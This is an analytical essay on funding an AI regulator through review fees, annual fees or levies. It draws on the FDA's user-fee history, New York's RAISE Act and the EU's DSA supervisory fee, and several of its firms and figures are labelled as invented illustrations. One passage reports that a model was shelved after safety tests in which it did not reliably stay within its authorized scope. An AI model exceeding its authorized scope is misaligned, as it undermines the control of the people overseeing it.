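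Suppose the authority costs $60 million a year and charters 30 companies, all in its first year. If companies pay only when they receive or renew a charter, each would owe $20 million at the start to cover ten years of costs, and the authority would then collect nothing until the renewals. Because the authority would charter only companies worth less than $1 billion, each would pay more than 2 percent of its value. Congress itself would approve the larger companies, including the leading frontier developers, whose models presumably need the most testing. The framework as described doesn't settle whether these larger companies would pay the authority anything. An annual charter fee on companies of every size would solve most of these problems, but it would be a levy rather than a fee for each review.

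### What happens when fewer models arrive

A regulator with a budget of $60 million that expects 20 reviews in a year would have to charge $3 million per review if fees were its only funding. If developers submitted only 12 models, it would collect $36 million and be $24 million short.

Now suppose it uses the FDA's split, with 80 percent from annual fees on six developers. Each developer then pays $8 million a year, and a review costs $600,000.

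| | Review fees only | 20 percent review fees, 80 percent annual fees |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per review | $3 million | $600,000 |
| Annual fee per developer | None | $8 million |
| Revenue from 20 reviews | $60 million | $60 million |
| Revenue from 12 reviews | $36 million | $55.2 million |
| Gap | $24 million | $4.8 million |

A reserve of ten weeks' spending, the FDA's minimum, would be about $11.5 million here, enough to cover the smaller gap twice. Even with the 14-week maximum, about $16.2 million, a regulator funded only by review fees would still be nearly $8 million short.

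The gap slightly overstates the shortfall, because 12 reviews cost less than 20. If each review requires $600,000 of computing and contract work that the regulator would not otherwise pay for, eight fewer reviews save $4.8 million. The mixed system then breaks even, while the other regulator is still $19.2 million short. Review fees should generally cover the costs that vary with the number of reviews, and another source should pay for the staff and secure facilities that the regulator needs anyway.

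Annual fees also have a weakness. If one of the six developers stops training frontier models, the regulator loses that developer's $8 million annual fee as well as its review fees, and can't raise the others' annual fees until the next year.

A regulator that reviews models at release might never have reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal safety tests in which it had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. If the United States had charged a fee at release, OpenAI would have owed nothing for this model, although a regulator would have had good reason to examine it. With the invented figures above, the lost fee would be $3 million, or 5 percent of the regulator's budget.

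How much a regulator loses when a developer holds back a model depends on when the fee is due. A regulator that relies on release fees loses the whole fee whenever a developer holds a model back as a precaution. Under the FDA's rules, a company pays on submission and gets 75 percent back if it withdraws before the agency accepts the application for filing. Under the same rules, a developer that paid $3 million and shelved its model before that point would forfeit $750,000. If the fee were due before training, the regulator would already have been paid.

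### How far AI resembles the drug business

A review fee makes sense only after a law requires the review. The FDA can insist on payment because a company can't legally sell a new drug without approval, and the agency won't accept an application until the company has paid what it owes. CAISI's testing is voluntary, so a $3 million charge would mainly discourage developers from asking for it.

An AI regulator would also have fewer payers than the FDA. The FDA expects about 66 paying applications and 2,815 program fees a year, and its application revenue still fell far below target in 2023. An AI regulator would start with perhaps 20 reviews a year. If they arrived at random around that average, a year with 12 or fewer would occur about once in 25 years. Real releases are less independent than this assumes, because a serious accident or a chip shortage could delay several developers at once.

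AI developers also change their models often. Drug companies change approved products too, and they file a *supplement* when they alter the label, the manufacturing process or the approved use. For fiscal 2026 the FDA forecast 140 original applications and about 4,760 supplements, or 34 for every original. Supplements carry no application fee, so the agency pays for reviewing them out of the pool.

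Copying this rule for AI would encourage developers to call a new model an update. Charging the full fee for every update would be worse in one respect, because it would give developers a reason to hold a safety fix until they could bundle it with other changes in one submission. The regulator would also gain revenue each time it decided a change was big enough to need a new review. A lower fee for smaller changes, like the FDA's half fee for applications without clinical data, would reduce these problems. The regulator would still need a workable definition of a substantial change, which the FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to set by rule.

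Internal use is harder to fit into a drug-style system. A drug company earns almost nothing from an unapproved drug, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model for its own software and research. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including internal deployment, among the main challenges for an approval system. A fee due at release would slightly increase the incentive to keep a model in-house, because the developer would avoid the fee as well as the review. Charging the fee when a large training run begins would remove that added incentive, provided the regulator could detect the run.

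Investigating incidents and monitoring how criminals use models already on sale would bring in no review fees, because nobody applies for this work. PDUFA fees can pay for comparable work on drug safety because the FDA pools them and collects most of them annually. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise combines charges for particular services with an annual fee. An AI regulator that relied on review fees alone would have to include the cost of monitoring in each fee. Developers with new models would then pay for monitoring old ones, and a developer that released nothing for a year would pay nothing that year, even if many people still used its models.

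## What drug user fees did to review speed, safety and priorities

PDUFA gave the FDA more money to hire reviewers, tied that money to deadlines, and made the agency negotiate with the drug industry every five years. Critics often treat these three changes as one. In *FDA Depends on Industry Funding; Money Comes with Strings Attached*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, Michael Carome of the consumer group Public Citizen said the system had "tilted the agency more towards protecting the interests of industry". Congress could have paid for the same reviewers with tax money and set the same deadlines, so it matters which of the three changes produced the results.

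### More money and faster reviews

Approval times fell sharply after the fees began. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. For priority drugs, which the FDA expects to work much better than existing treatments, it fell from 21 months to 6. Over the same years, the FDA increased its review staff from the equivalent of about 1,300 full-time employees to 2,300, and the share of review spending paid for by fees rose from 7 percent to nearly half.

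The improvement had started before the fees, though. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995) found that the average time to approval fell from 33 months for applications submitted in 1987 to 19 months for those submitted in 1992. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the fall, because GAO stopped counting in May 1995 and so missed the slowest approvals among the 1992 applications. The share of all applications that the FDA approved within two years is a fairer measure, and it rose from 23 percent for 1987 applications to 36 percent for 1991 and 39 percent for 1992. Congress passed PDUFA in October 1992, and hiring and training reviewers takes time, so fees can explain very little of that rise.

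Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) used 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 to estimate how staffing affected review times. Review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff, and the amount of funding seemed to matter much more than its source. The FDA had already been adding staff for about five years when the fees began, according to HealthDay's *Drug Company Fees to FDA Don't Buy Special Treatment*. Daniel Carpenter, the lead author, said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) that tests for any effect of PDUFA beyond the extra staff were "unrevealing".

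The estimate of 3.3 months saved per 100 staff can't hold for the whole expansion, because the 1,000 staff in GAO's count would then have taken 33 months off a 27-month process. Either later hires saved less time than earlier ones, or the two studies counted staff differently.

Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, gave the law more credit, estimating that it accounted for about two-thirds of the fall in approval times from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. By this estimate, the 2002 figure would have been about 21 months without the law.

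Carpenter and colleagues tested whether the source of the money mattered after accounting for staff numbers, while Berndt and colleagues estimated the law's total effect, including that of the staff it paid for. Both findings can be right if PDUFA worked mainly by paying for reviewers. For an AI regulator, that is an argument for a bigger budget, and for fees only if taxpayers won't provide the money.

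### What the deadlines changed

Berndt and colleagues found that much of PDUFA's effect on speed came between 1992 and 1997. Under the 1997 renewal, the FDA gradually shortened its goal for reviewing standard applications from 12 months to 10, but the median approval time for standard drugs with a new active ingredient rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2000 and 2001.

The deadline applies to the FDA's response, which doesn't have to be an approval, so approvals can get slower even as the deadline gets shorter. The FDA's 1995 performance report noted that the goals did not prescribe approval times. When reviewers finished late in the period and still had concerns, the agency could send an "approvable letter", which promised approval if the company resolved certain problems. The letter met the deadline and started another round of review. GAO found that the FDA approved 54 percent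 of standard applications in the first round in 1998 and only 37 percent in 2001. An AI regulator could meet a similar deadline by sending the developer a list of questions on the last day.

Deadlines might also lead reviewers to approve drugs they would otherwise have examined for longer. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008. Approvals bunched in the weeks before deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal of drugs approved at other times. The estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

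This design has an advantage over comparing drugs from before and after 1992. The FDA reviewed both groups of drugs under the same fee system and after the same negotiations with industry, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the deadlines.

The FDA said it could not replicate the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The FDA then published its own data on 314 drugs with new active ingredients that companies submitted from 1993 through 2004. It counted a drug as a deadline approval if it approved the drug in the first round and in the last two months of the review period. A boxed warning is the most serious warning on a drug's label.

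| | Deadline approvals | All other approvals | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved | 88 | 226 | |
| Safety withdrawals through 2007 | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) | 0.19 |
| New boxed warnings through 2007 | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) | 0.395 |

The p-value of 0.19 means that a difference in withdrawals at least this large would occur about 19 percent of the time even if timing had no effect. That is above the usual 5 percent threshold, so the FDA's data do not show that deadline approvals were more dangerous.

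These results don't show that the approvals were equally safe either. Deadline approvals were still withdrawn at about twice the rate of other approvals, and the odds ratio of 2.2 is well within the range that Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn estimated. The five withdrawn deadline drugs included Vioxx, a painkiller that caused heart attacks. If two of the other six withdrawn drugs had also been deadline approvals, the difference would have been statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

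The FDA's definition may also miss part of any effect. Four of the six withdrawn drugs in the comparison group had gone through two or three rounds of review, and later rounds have deadlines too. According to Fierce Pharma, Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, told an industry conference that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. That is hard to reconcile with 88 out of 314, or 28 percent, unless many approvals in later rounds also came close to a deadline.

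In 2012 Carpenter and three new co-authors again reported a link between review deadlines and safety problems after approval. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained clear errors. Confounding is a real difficulty here because a drug with an ambiguous safety record may keep reviewers busy until the deadline and also cause more harm later, even if the deadline didn't rush anyone.

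Both sides' evidence suggests that deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. Whether they made the decisions worse is still unsettled, mainly because companies withdraw so few drugs. An AI regulator would have even fewer cases to learn from, which is a good reason to let it extend a deadline when reviewers face new questions about a model.

### Safety before and after the fees

A comparison of drugs approved before and after 1992 reflects the combined effects of money, deadlines and negotiation. GAO counted 193 drugs with new active ingredients approved from 1985 through 1992, of which six (3.10 percent) were later withdrawn for safety reasons. Of the 259 approved over the next eight years, nine (3.47 percent) were withdrawn, about one more than the earlier rate would have produced.

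GAO found a larger increase when it compared four-year periods. The withdrawal rate rose from 1.56 percent for drugs approved from 1993 through 1996 to 5.34 percent for those approved from 1997 through 2000. The FDA correctly objected that a few withdrawals could swing these figures, but GAO stood by both comparisons. Safety problems with drugs approved near the end of the period had also had little time to emerge. Vioxx, approved in 1999, stayed on the market until 2004, two years after GAO's report.

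Later studies did not find a clear increase in drug withdrawals. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, found no statistically significant difference in withdrawal rates before and after PDUFA. Applied Clinical Trials reported that Tufts University's drug development center found no link either, and that its director said the rate had dropped since 2000. But Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Withdrawal Rate In Post-User Fee Era Higher Than Pre-PDUFA* reported that the FDA's own drug center had found the rate gradually rising above its pre-PDUFA level.

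Withdrawals are a poor measure of safety. GAO noted that the diabetes drug Rezulin stayed on sale despite deaths from liver failure until the FDA had approved safer alternatives, while the antibiotic Raxar came off the market after relatively few reports of harm because doctors already had other options. By the late 1990s, about half of the new drugs approved in the United States were sold there first, so rare side effects that might once have appeared in Europe first were more likely to appear in American patients.

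Faster approval may let through a few more dangerous drugs, but it also gets useful ones to patients sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues tried to weigh the harm against the benefit in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), and estimated PDUFA's net benefit to companies and consumers at $14 billion to $31 billion. In an earlier version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), they estimated that producers alone gained $11 billion to $13 billion.

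The total depends on how much harm one attributes to drugs that companies later withdrew. A higher estimate of the harm from Vioxx alone could reduce the total considerably. The method would also need changes before anyone applied it to AI. A drug mostly affects the patients who take it, but a dangerous model can hurt people who never used it. A developer that has published a model's weights also can't withdraw them the way a company can withdraw a drug.

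### What the industry obtained, and what other work lost

The original law let the FDA spend fees only on activities necessary for reviewing drug applications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. The FDA could not use the money to look for side effects after a drug went on sale.

At the 1997 renewal, the FDA promised more help to companies still developing drugs. It agreed to answer requests for formal meetings within 14 days, schedule the most important ones within 60 days, and prepare minutes within 30 days afterward. In fiscal 2001 it scheduled 1,361 meetings, according to GAO. Reviewers estimated that a meeting involving every scientific discipline took between 125 and 545 staff hours. If every meeting had involved all the disciplines, the meetings would have taken more than 100 reviewers' full working time for the year, even at the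 low estimate.

These meetings may well have improved the drugs and the applications. The FDA has told Congress that extensive consultation with companies helped it use new science in its decisions. But the meetings took time, and reviewers in the FDA's biologics center averaged about 12 days of training and professional development a year, compared with the 20 the agency recommended. The FDA also lost 10.5 percent of its medical officers a year, about twice the rate at the National Institutes of Health, and officials blamed higher salaries in the drug industry. An AI regulator that promised developers frequent meetings would probably face similar demands on its specialists' time, and it could lose those specialists to the firms they had been meeting.

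In October 2002, ten years after the original law, the FDA was first allowed to spend fees on safety work after a drug's approval. It could use them to monitor a new drug for its first two years on the market, or three if the drug needed more than standard labeling. The agency planned to spend about $71 million on this work over five years and hire 100 people. That was roughly $14 million a year, compared with the $170 million or so in fees it expected to spend on reviews in 2002.

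The industry's two main trade associations had supported the change, so negotiation with the companies paying the fees did not always crowd out safety. Responding to comments on a later renewal, the FDA cited another $50 million for safety research on drugs already in use. Still, for the program's first decade, a company's fees could speed up its drug's approval but could not fund checks on whether the drug was harming people. An AI regulator could avoid this if it were allowed from the start to spend fees on monitoring released models.

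The FDA's other work shrank as drug review grew. Between fiscal 1992 and 2000, the share of the agency's spending on everything else, including food and medical devices, fell from 83 to 71 percent. Staff for this work fell from 7,736 to 6,571. The FDA reported that it was inspecting fewer medical device makers.

FDA officials gave GAO two explanations for why other programs lost resources. The agency usually spent 3 to 10 percent more public money on drug review than the law required, because it couldn't calculate its exact spending until the end of the year and wanted to be sure of meeting the minimum. Congress had also failed to cover about $250 million in mandatory pay raises from 1994 through 2001, so the agency cut staff outside drug review to pay for them. The unfunded raises would have hurt other programs even without PDUFA, although the fee rules made drug review harder to cut.

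Industry's share of the cost of drug review kept rising. Public money for review stayed roughly flat after inflation, according to the National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System*, so the growth came from fees. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2017) reported in *Speed, Safety, and Industry Funding* that by 2017 industry was paying 75 percent of the cost of the scientific review of drugs. They agreed that fees had sped up approvals when the FDA was short of public money. But according to Corporations and Health Watch's *Growing Drug Industry Influence on FDA* (2017), they also concluded that the fees had fundamentally changed how the agency dealt with the industry, and that this might increase the risk of unsafe or ineffective products reaching patients.

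It is much harder to show that negotiation changed decisions about particular drugs. Public Citizen's *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate* cites the group's 1998 survey, in which FDA medical reviewers said they had opposed the approval of 27 drugs that the agency had approved in the previous three years. That is worrying, but there is no comparable survey from before 1992, and senior officials sometimes have good reasons to overrule a reviewer. David Kessler, the former FDA commissioner who helped establish the fees, told POGO that the agency was stronger "on balance" because of them, but warned that "subtle biases" could creep in.

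Researchers could study staffing because it was already growing before the fees, and deadlines because some approvals come closer to them than others. They have no such comparison for negotiation, because each renewal applied to the whole program. The FDA never reviewed a group of similar drugs with the same money and deadlines but without an agreement with industry. The commitment letters list what the FDA promised, but researchers can't tell from them what it would have promised without negotiating with companies.

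The law calls for monthly meetings with patient and consumer groups while the FDA negotiates fees with industry, but the agency held only six in more than a year before the last renewal, according to *Yale experts urge reforming* (Hayes, 2025). The Yale researchers whose article Hayes describes propose including those groups in the talks and having the FDA publish its responses to comments on the draft letter. Legislators designing fees for AI developers could go further and leave the regulator's goals out of the negotiations.

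### Layoffs and a shutdown in 2025

Fee income did not protect the FDA from staff cuts. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, but said drug reviewers would keep theirs. The Yale researchers argued that the agency needed the fees to maintain its capacity, because large layoffs were under way and further budget cuts had been proposed. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary had said a month earlier that he favored lower fees.

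A government can dismiss staff paid from fees as easily as staff paid from taxes. The fees companies have already paid can then sit in the reserve instead of paying for faster reviews. Protecting an AI regulator's income would therefore do little for its work if the executive branch could stop it from hiring.

During the shutdown that autumn, the FDA drew on its reserve to keep reviewing applications it had already received, but without an appropriation it could not accept new ones that required a fee. A company that missed the September 30 cutoff had to wait for the government to reopen. Under the same rule, an AI regulator could finish the reviews it had started but would have to turn away new applications that required a fee. If approval were compulsory, developers could not legally release those models in the meantime.

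## Levies on large AI developers

A levy raises the same amount however many models developers release in a year. Under cost recovery, each firm's bill is the approved budget multiplied by the firm's share of the total charge base. Because the budget is set first, the choice of charge base affects only how the total is divided among firms, which gives them good reason to contest it.

### Five firms and a $100 million budget

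Suppose a regulator needs to raise $100 million a year from five firms. Firm A earns most of its money from advertising and cloud services, while the other four sell only AI.

| Firm | Group revenue | AI revenue | Training compute (units of 10^26 operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 billion | $25 billion | 30 |
| B | $30 billion | $30 billion | 40 |
| C | $15 billion | $15 billion | 20 |
| D | $4 billion | $4 billion | 8 |
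| E | $1 billion | $1 billion | 2 |

Each firm's bill, in millions of dollars, then depends on the charge base:

| Firm | Equal shares | Group revenue | AI revenue | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0 | 80.0 | 33.3 | 30.0 |
| B | 20.0 | 12.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| C | 20.0 | 6.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| D | 20.0 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| E | 20.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Largest payer's share | 20% | 80% (A) | 40% (B) | 40% (B) |

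Equal shares would cost firm E 2 percent of its revenue and firm A 0.01 percent. A levy on group revenue has the opposite problem. Firm A would pay four-fifths of the cost of AI oversight, largely because of its advertising sales. Counting only AI revenue would save A $46.7 million a year and more than triple B's bill. If a law divided the cost "by revenue" without defining revenue, lobbyists and courts would have to settle which revenue counts.

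The largest payer's share also matters to the regulator. If A disputed its bill and withheld payment during the lawsuit, the regulator would receive $20 million of its $100 million under a levy on group revenue, compared with $80 million under equal shares.

### How a firm could shrink its share

Suppose firm B reports 30 units of training compute instead of 40. The total falls from 100 to 90, and B's share falls from 40 percent to a third. B saves $6.7 million, which the other four firms have to pay. In general, a firm with a true share *s* that hides a fraction *d* of its charge base pays this share instead:

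*s*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *sd*)

The regulator still collects $100 million, so B's rivals have a stronger financial reason than the regulator to check B's figures. They usually can't, because developers treat training compute as a trade secret. Errors that affect every firm by the same proportion don't change anyone's bill, even if the regulator overestimates all five firms' compute by half.

Equal shares require counting only the number of firms, and they benefit the largest firms most. A firm can still reduce its bill by merging. If D and E merged, the four remaining firms would each pay $25 million, and the combined company would pay $15 million less than D and E would have paid separately.

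Revenue is harder to fake because large companies publish audited accounts. A levy based on a group's total revenue favors specialist AI developers over conglomerates, while one based only on AI revenue does the opposite. AI revenue is also easier to manipulate, since a company that adds an AI assistant to its office software without raising the price can report that the assistant earned almost nothing. A developer that gives its models away may have very little AI revenue to report, even if the models are very dangerous.

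Profit is the easiest levy base for a company to shrink. A developer can spend its earnings on research and report a loss, or a corporate group can move profit between subsidiaries through the prices they charge each other. A levy on profit would shift costs from fast-growing developers to established companies with steady earnings.

Training compute is the base most closely tied to what a frontier regulator worries about, but it is a crude measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. A levy on it favors firms that earn money by running models over firms that keep training new ones. A developer could reduce its bill by training through a foreign affiliate that doesn't report, or by training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The base also varies from year to year, since a firm that finishes a huge training run in December might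 have little to declare the following year. Averaging over several years, as the FDA does when it forecasts drug applications, would reduce the swings.

Spending on computing covers research and the running of released models as well as training, so it tracks a developer's whole activity more closely than spending on training alone. But firms that rent computing power are hard to compare with firms that own data centers. A developer that rents has invoices, while the costs of one that owns its chips include electricity and depreciation, and its accountants have some freedom in deciding how fast the chips lose value. A cloud company that also develops models can choose the price one division charges the other.

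None of these levies would have much effect on what firms of this size build. Firm B's $40 million is just over 0.1% of its revenue. That is still enough to give the firm a reason to arrange its accounts to lower the levy, so a regulator should prefer to base the levy on a figure that an outsider can audit.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York has enacted a levy on AI developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version, bill S8828, on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits the levy to *large frontier developers*, defined as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Fine-tuning and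 other later training count toward the 10^26. The law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, wherever the company is based.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced a definition of a large developer based on computing with the revenue test. A startup that spends billions on training but sells very little therefore owes nothing until the year after its revenue passes $500 million. Smaller frontier developers still have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, so the state's AI office, DIGIT, will handle reports from companies that don't contribute to its costs. The test also includes affiliates' revenue, so a small AI laboratory inside a large corporation pays.

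The payment rule is in section 1428 of the state's code, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026). A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without having a current disclosure statement on file "and paying the required share". It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. DIGIT will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so the public will know which companies pay.

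The Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, then charges these developers "in pro rata shares" for the operating expenses of administering the law, including "all direct and indirect costs". *Pro rata* means in proportion, but the statute doesn't specify in proportion to what, and it sets no ceiling on the total. Developers don't have to include revenue or computing figures in the disclosure statement, although DIGIT can demand additional information and write regulations to fill gaps in the law.

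By the end of November 2026, a month before the law takes effect, the department had apparently not published a method or an amount for the assessments. The National Law Review's guide of November 30 gives details such as the filing deadline for quarterly risk summaries, but no figure or formula for the assessments. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* includes paying assessments in the state's list of duties but also gives no amount.

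The best available guide to the total levy is the state budget, which sets aside $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If the department recovered all of that from the five invented firms in equal shares, each would owe $2.08 million. If it divided the total by group revenue instead, firm A would owe $8.3 million and firm E about $42,000. The actual amounts could be quite different. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that DIGIT made its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, only in September. Other department staff were already working on the law, and the developers may have to pay part of those salaries as an indirect cost.

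After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a disclosure statement or correct false information. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. The daily fine doesn't apply to late payment, for which DIGIT can instead impose "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean a penalty on top of the original bill, so that a developer that owed $2 million would pay $4 million, or only the original bill, in which case paying late would cost nothing extra.

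The attorney general can also sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but these penalties cover documents, false statements, incident reports and breaches of a developer's own safety framework, not nonpayment. The strongest sanction for nonpayment is therefore the bar on operating in New York, since losing access to the state would cost a large developer far more than any fine. The state hasn't explained how it would enforce that bar. When it opened its registration portal, a spokesperson declined to detail how it would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

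The levy probably won't cover every public cost of the law. It pays for administration, but the attorney general, who runs a separate office, brings the lawsuits. Taxpayers will presumably fund the AI enforcement unit she announced in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that California has no matching disclosure requirement for large developers, although its frontier AI law, SB 53, has the same computing and revenue thresholds.

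#### An earlier levy on virtual currency

New York took a similar approach to cryptocurrency. New York State Assembly's *NY A09008*, a budget bill from the 2021–2022 session, required the Department of Financial Services to charge the virtual-currency businesses it regulates for the department's operating expenses. The department took about a year to adopt a regulation with the details. On the same schedule, starting in March 2026, AI developers would learn how they will be charged in the spring of 2027, several months after it becomes illegal to operate without paying.

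The department could borrow part of its approach from financial supervision, where examiners can record the hours they spend on each firm. Charging by staff time would tie a developer's bill to the work it causes. But it would also raise the bill when a developer reported more incidents, which could discourage the reporting DIGIT depends on. Hours spent on incident reports should therefore go into the common pool.

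#### Donated money at Binghamton

New York will also draw on technical expertise that the levy doesn't fund. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. According to The Paypers, the center is backed by $55 million in donations and capital, more than five times what the state budgeted for implementing the act.

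If the center doesn't charge DIGIT for this help, developers will pay less and donors will in effect fund part of the regulator's work. A gift can run out. Spread over ten years, $55 million is $5.5 million a year, and part of it is capital, which may be for buildings and equipment rather than salaries. Donors can also influence an evaluator, so the center should disclose whether any of them has a financial interest in the companies it evaluates.

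### The EU's fee on very large platforms

The best-documented recent levy on technology companies is charged under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission directly supervises the services with the most users, generally those with at least 45 million a month in the EU, and their owners pay for the supervision. There were 24 of these services at the end of 2025, according to the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

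Each year the Commission estimates its costs for the next year and divides them among the services. The division depends on each service's average monthly users and on how many days of the current year the service spent under direct supervision:

basic amount = estimated cost × (the service's users × its days under supervision) ÷ (the sum of that product for all services)

The law caps each provider's fee at 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income in the previous year (European Commission, 2023). If a provider's fee would exceed its cap, the Commission's detailed rules shift the excess to providers that are still below theirs.

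A company with no profit pays nothing, however many users it has, because its fee limit is zero. The limit is fairly tight even for profitable companies. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025), and the rules allow a fee that large only if a company makes at least €22 billion in profit.

This cap would work badly for frontier AI. Suppose that, of the five invented firms, A makes a profit of $50 billion, D makes $400 million and E makes $100 million, while B and C lose money because they spend so much on computing. The cap would limit A's levy to $25 million, D's to $200,000 and E's to $50,000. Even if the regulator shifted as much of the levy as possible between firms, it could collect only $25.25 million of its $100 million, and B, which trains the most, would pay nothing. A cap based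 on revenue would still protect small firms without exempting large ones that lose money.

The Commission has been able to collect enough to cover its costs because they are small compared with the profits of the largest platforms. It charged €58.2 million in 2024 for supervision in 2025, europe.pub reported, but spent €42.56 million on the tasks the fee covers, about €15.6 million less. One reason is that the Commission added 80 people in 2025 later than it had planned, so the fee paid for the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff. A levy based on estimates needs a rule for such surpluses, and the simplest is to subtract them from a later bill.

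Taxpayers paid another €3.57 million for DSA work outside the fee, such as general policy guidance and help with supervising smaller platforms. The platforms' fees are "external assigned revenue", which means the Commission can spend them only on the work it collected them for. Some of that work already involves AI. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against X, the social network, over risks from its AI system Grok.

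#### The fight over counting users

Meta and TikTok sued over their fees for 2023. The Commission had divided that year's bill using estimates of each service's users, based on data from two outside companies, SensorTower and Similarweb. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the user numbers that platforms report.

On September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled both companies' fee decisions, though not for that reason. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the judges accepted that the Commission could use one method to count every platform's users, because the platforms counted users in different ways, some had claimed confidentiality, and the fee depends on a service's size relative to the others rather than on its exact number of users. But the Commission had made a procedural mistake by attaching the method to the individual fee decisions. The method was an essential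 part of the fee, so it belonged in a *delegated act*. This is a more formal kind of rule, for which the Commission has to consult experts from each member state and which the European Parliament or the Council can block.

The companies still had to pay. The court found nothing wrong with the obligation itself and kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025). That gave the Commission time to adopt the method properly and issue new decisions. Otherwise, the Commission might have had to refund two of its largest payers because of a procedural error.

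The Commission called the ruling a formal correction, Brussels Signal reported. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Commission could comply with the judgments by adopting a new delegated act on counting users or by amending the existing fee regulation. It had not adopted such an act by November 10, 2026, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). It is less clear whether the Commission has amended the fee regulation. Meanwhile, it kept charging fees, including a round in 2025 to pay for supervision in 2026.

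In March 2026 the EU's Official Journal published new lawsuits against the DSA supervisory fee from Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and the pornography site Stripchat, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee published* (2026). The companies object to the user figures and to the Commission's use of group-wide profit for the cap. The second objection matters for any levy linked to profit, because a group could lower its cap by booking profits elsewhere if only the local subsidiary's profit counted.

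Two counts of the same website's users can differ widely. In a separate case about whether Stripchat was large enough for direct supervision, its owner reported about 31 million monthly users, after removing duplicate visits and then subtracting another 49 percent for people who looked at one page and left. The Commission considered the second subtraction unjustified, because the starting figure already excluded such visitors, and arrived at about 62 million. The owner later revised its figure to 37 million. In October 2026 the General Court upheld the Commission's approach. A levy based on the owner's first count would have been roughly half of one based on the Commission's.

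Disputes over training compute could be just as large. Developers might disagree about whether to count failed runs, the computing used to generate synthetic training data, or the training of a larger model whose outputs were used to train a smaller one. New York's statute requires pro rata shares but doesn't specify the base for calculating them, the same gap that caused the Commission's trouble. European rulings don't bind New York, and American limits on delegating the power to set charges differ. Still, the department would be wise to adopt its method as a regulation, after public comment, before it sends the first bill.

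### Charging the companies that supply computing power

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Mark Thomas (2026), a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, proposes an industry body under government supervision. He would fund it by charging compute providers, the companies that supply computing power, instead of AI developers. The providers would pass the cost on to their customers through higher prices. A statute would set a minimum and maximum charge as a percentage of compute spending, and the body would set its budget within those limits, with its supervisor's approval.

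One of Thomas's two main reasons for charging providers is that everyone who runs AI on American infrastructure would contribute, including people who use foreign models or models with published weights. A levy on developers can easily miss these models. For example, if a foreign developer publishes a model's weights and an American company runs the model in a rented data center, the developer may have no American office to bill, but the data center's owner does.

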